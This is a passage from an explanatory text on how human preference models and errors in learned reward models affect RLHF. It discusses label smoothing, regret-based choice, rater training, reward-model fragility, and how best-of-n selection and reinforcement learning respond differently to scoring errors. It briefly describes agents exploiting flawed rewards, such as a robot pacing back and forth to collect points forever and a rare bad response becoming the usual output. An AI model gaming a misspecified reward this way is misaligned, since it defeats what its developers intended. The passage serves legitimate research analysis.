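Lee and colleagues also tried to protect the learner from wrong answers with *label smoothing*, which replaces each label of 1 with 0.95 and each 0 with 0.05. It barely helped on one walking task, with 500 answers from the rater that was wrong 10 per cent of the time. They describe this as following Christiano and colleagues, who instead put a lapse rate in the model, which accounts for wrong answers without changing the scores. Smoothing can stop a network from fitting individual mistakes, but it also shrinks the gaps between scores further. When the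 true gap is very large, this rater picks the better clip 90 per cent of the time, which gives a fitted gap of 2.20, and smoothing lowers it to 1.82. The weak result is therefore little evidence of how well a lapse rate would have worked.

Asking about pairs on which the reward model is uncertain can work better than picking pairs at random, but it doesn't do so reliably. Lee and colleagues got better results this way on the harder walking task, although more of those questions ended in ties. Christiano and colleagues had found a similar method worse than random choice on some tasks.

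### Judging a clip by where it leads

The simulated raters in *B-Pref* all judged clips by the rewards inside them, but people may judge differently. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people choose by *regret*, which here means how far a clip's behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Each clip has a total reward of −2, so Christiano and colleagues' model predicts an even split. Knox and colleagues' model uses regret, which is how far the best total still possible after the clip falls below the best total possible from the start, −5. After two steps towards the goal, the robot can still achieve −2 − 3 = −5, so the regret is 0.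 After two steps away, the best it can achieve is −2 − 7 = −9, so the regret is 4. The model applies the logistic function to the difference in regret and predicts that 98 per cent of raters will prefer the first clip.

Knox and colleagues tested this on people recruited online, who first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move cost a dollar or two, with small bonuses for coins. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed than it had started. The correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs large enough to test. The researchers report that regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did,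 and that rewards learned with the regret model generally led to better driving.

The choice of comparisons also affected this result. With only the first batch of pairs, the summed-reward model led to driving worse than random moves, so Knox and colleagues collected a second batch specifically to improve its results. The experiment also can't show whether people were judging the van's decisions or the positions they led to, because nothing in the van's world happened by chance and a good decision always led to a good position. If chance played a part, a rater might credit a sensible decision that turned out badly, as the regret model assumes, or might look only at the van's final prospects.

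*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where raters choose by regret but the developer interprets their answers as judgements of summed reward. In the five-step example, the learned number for each step would be 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, measuring how much worse the step is than the best one available. A robot that maximizes the sum of these numbers still heads for the goal, so the mistake can be harmless. But if the compared clips are equally long, adding 1.5 to every number would fit the comparisons just as well. The robot would then gain 1.5 for each step towards the goal and lose only 0.5 for each step away, so it could keep earning points forever by going back and forth.

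This problem doesn't arise for most chat models, because regret and total reward predict the same preference when both outputs start from the same prompt and end the task. It could matter for systems whose raters judge excerpts from longer work.

### Teaching raters to fit the model

If people don't choose as the model assumes, a developer can change the model or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach on the delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They first displayed each clip's total reward or regret beside the clip, without telling people to use the number. People's choices became more consistent with whichever number they saw, and the rewards learned from those choices led to near-optimal driving more often.

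A real developer doesn't know the reward and so can't display it. In the next experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to work out one of the two quantities themselves, with ten people in each group. Both trained groups followed their assigned model more closely than an untrained group did. The significance tests compared individual answers, so ten people counted as about 500 observations, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks.

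Rewards learned from people who followed the preference model more closely weren't always better. Rewards from the group trained on regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those from the untrained group, but rewards from the group trained on total reward led to comparatively poor driving. One possible reason is that total reward doesn't account for where a clip leads, so people who follow it convey less information.

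The training also has to carry over to tasks whose reward nobody can write down. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took a small step toward testing this by training people on the delivery task and then asking them about a spaceship game with different rewards. People trained on total reward still followed that model, but people trained on regret followed the regret model no better than untrained people did, and they reported more trouble concentrating. Regret takes more effort to work out, so the regret model may be harder to teach even though it describes people better. Changing only the wording of the question takes almost no extra effort, and it helped in some settings and for some models.

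### The right model with the wrong data

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, show how much can go wrong even when the choice model is correct. They generated every comparison from a Bradley–Terry model and trained a simulated running robot together with its reward model. They then froze the reward model and used it to train new robots from scratch.

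They varied how long the first robot practised between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the first robot ran better, but new robots trained with the learned reward ran worse. A developer who checked only the first robot would therefore have chosen the reward model that was worst for training new ones. This is probably because a skilled robot produces mostly good clips, so the reward model is trained on few comparisons involving the clumsy movements that every new robot starts with.

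In a second task, an agent had to stay inside one of two rooms. The first agent rarely left it, so the data included little about the other room, and some reward models happened to give that room high scores. New agents trained on a single reward model sometimes went there and earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the first one. Averaging reduced the models' errors because each had made different ones. These tasks are simple, and they caution that the same remedies may not work at a larger scale.

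Direct preference optimization has a related weakness. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites work from the same year showing that, even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a language model may be too limited to represent the reward behind them.

### Picking one output and training on the score

A developer can use a reward model to pick the best of several responses, or to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The same error in its scores can be harmless in one use and serious in the other.

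| Error in the scores | Picking the best of several | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Every gap is half its true size | No effect | Halving the penalty weight corrects it |
| Large gaps shrink more than small ones | No effect if the order survives | Changes how often the system gives each response, and which risks it takes |
| Every moment's reward is too high by the same amount | No effect between clips of equal length | Can make a robot avoid finishing its task |
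| One rare, bad response scores too high | Matters only if it is among the candidates | Training can make it the usual response |

The random answers in the second row show this difference. Picking the higher-scoring of two responses gives the same result whether the gap is 6 or 2.90. The size of the gap matters in reinforcement learning, where the best trade-off multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/β), as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out. Roughly halving β would restore the gap of 2.90 to about 6, but it would also raise the gap of 0.89 to about 1.8. If the two responses in that second pair were the only options, a language model that should give the better one 73 per cent of the time would then give it about 86 per cent of the time.

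When actions have uncertain results, the shrinking can change which one is best. Suppose a safe action always leads to an outcome worth 1, while a risky action has a one in four chance of an outcome worth 6 and otherwise leads to one worth 0. The risky action is better on average, at 1.5. If raters have compared each of the two good outcomes only with the one worth 0, and the developer ignores a 10 per cent lapse rate, the good outcomes get scores of 0.89 and 2.90. The risky action then averages only 0.72, so the system learns to choose the safe one, even though it ranks the three outcomes correctly.

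Knox and colleagues use a similar lottery to show that comparisons of outcomes can fail to reveal whether a gamble is worth taking. The gamble loses 10 half the time and wins a prize the other half, and the alternative is a safe 0. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth taking, but if it is 9, the safe option is better. Raters who never err will rank the prize above the safe option and the safe option above the loss in both cases, so the size of the prize could be inferred only from raters' mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they would choose the safe option over the prize about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize is 9, and once in 60,000 if it is 11. With a 10 per cent lapse rate, they would do so about 5 per cent of the time in both cases, and no realistic number of comparisons could distinguish the two prizes.

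The last row of the table matters most for a language model. Suppose one bad response has a starting probability of one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 2 points above all the others, which are equally good. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of 500 responses will select it on about one prompt in 2,000. With reinforcement learning and a β of 0.1, its weight grows by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, so the optimal policy gives it 99.8 per cent of the time. Training may never find such a rare response, but once it does, the reward will make it more likely. A single wrong score is enough to cause this, and it could come from a poor choice model or just as easily from a lack of comparisons involving similar responses.

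The training method can still matter when choosing the best of several responses, because methods can differ in how well they rank the top ones. It did matter in the best-of-500 tests by Sun and colleagues.

### An experiment that would settle the question

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, dated October 2026, still describes the effect of a false Bradley–Terry assumption on trained models as less studied. Measuring that effect would take an experiment that follows the same answers from the raters to the finished system.

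Such an experiment could use simulated raters who share a known reward and differ only in how they choose. Some would follow the Bradley–Terry curve, some Thurstone's, and some would answer at random 10 per cent of the time. From each set of answers, researchers would train one reward model with the correct curve and one with a wrong curve, then use each to pick the best of several responses and to run reinforcement learning. They should also vary the share of wrong answers separately from the curve, which *B-Pref* did not do. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether the differences between the two models' results are larger than the differences between runs that vary only in their seed.

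Human raters would then compare all three pairs among three responses for each of a few hundred prompts. Researchers would train some reward models on every pair and others without the third, to measure how often a missing comparison changes what the trained system does, as it did in the cycle. They would also train one system with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and another with the choice model that best predicts held-out answers. Both systems should end up equally far from the starting model, because otherwise one might do better only because it moved further.

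New raters would then compare the two systems' responses. With 2,500 independent comparisons, the standard error is one percentage point. If the system using the better choice model won 55 per cent of the time after reinforcement learning but 50 per cent when picking the best of several responses, the sizes of the reward gaps would probably explain the difference. If it won about 50 per cent of the time in both cases, while adding the missing pairs made a clear difference, developers would do better to spend their money on choosing comparisons than on refining the curve.
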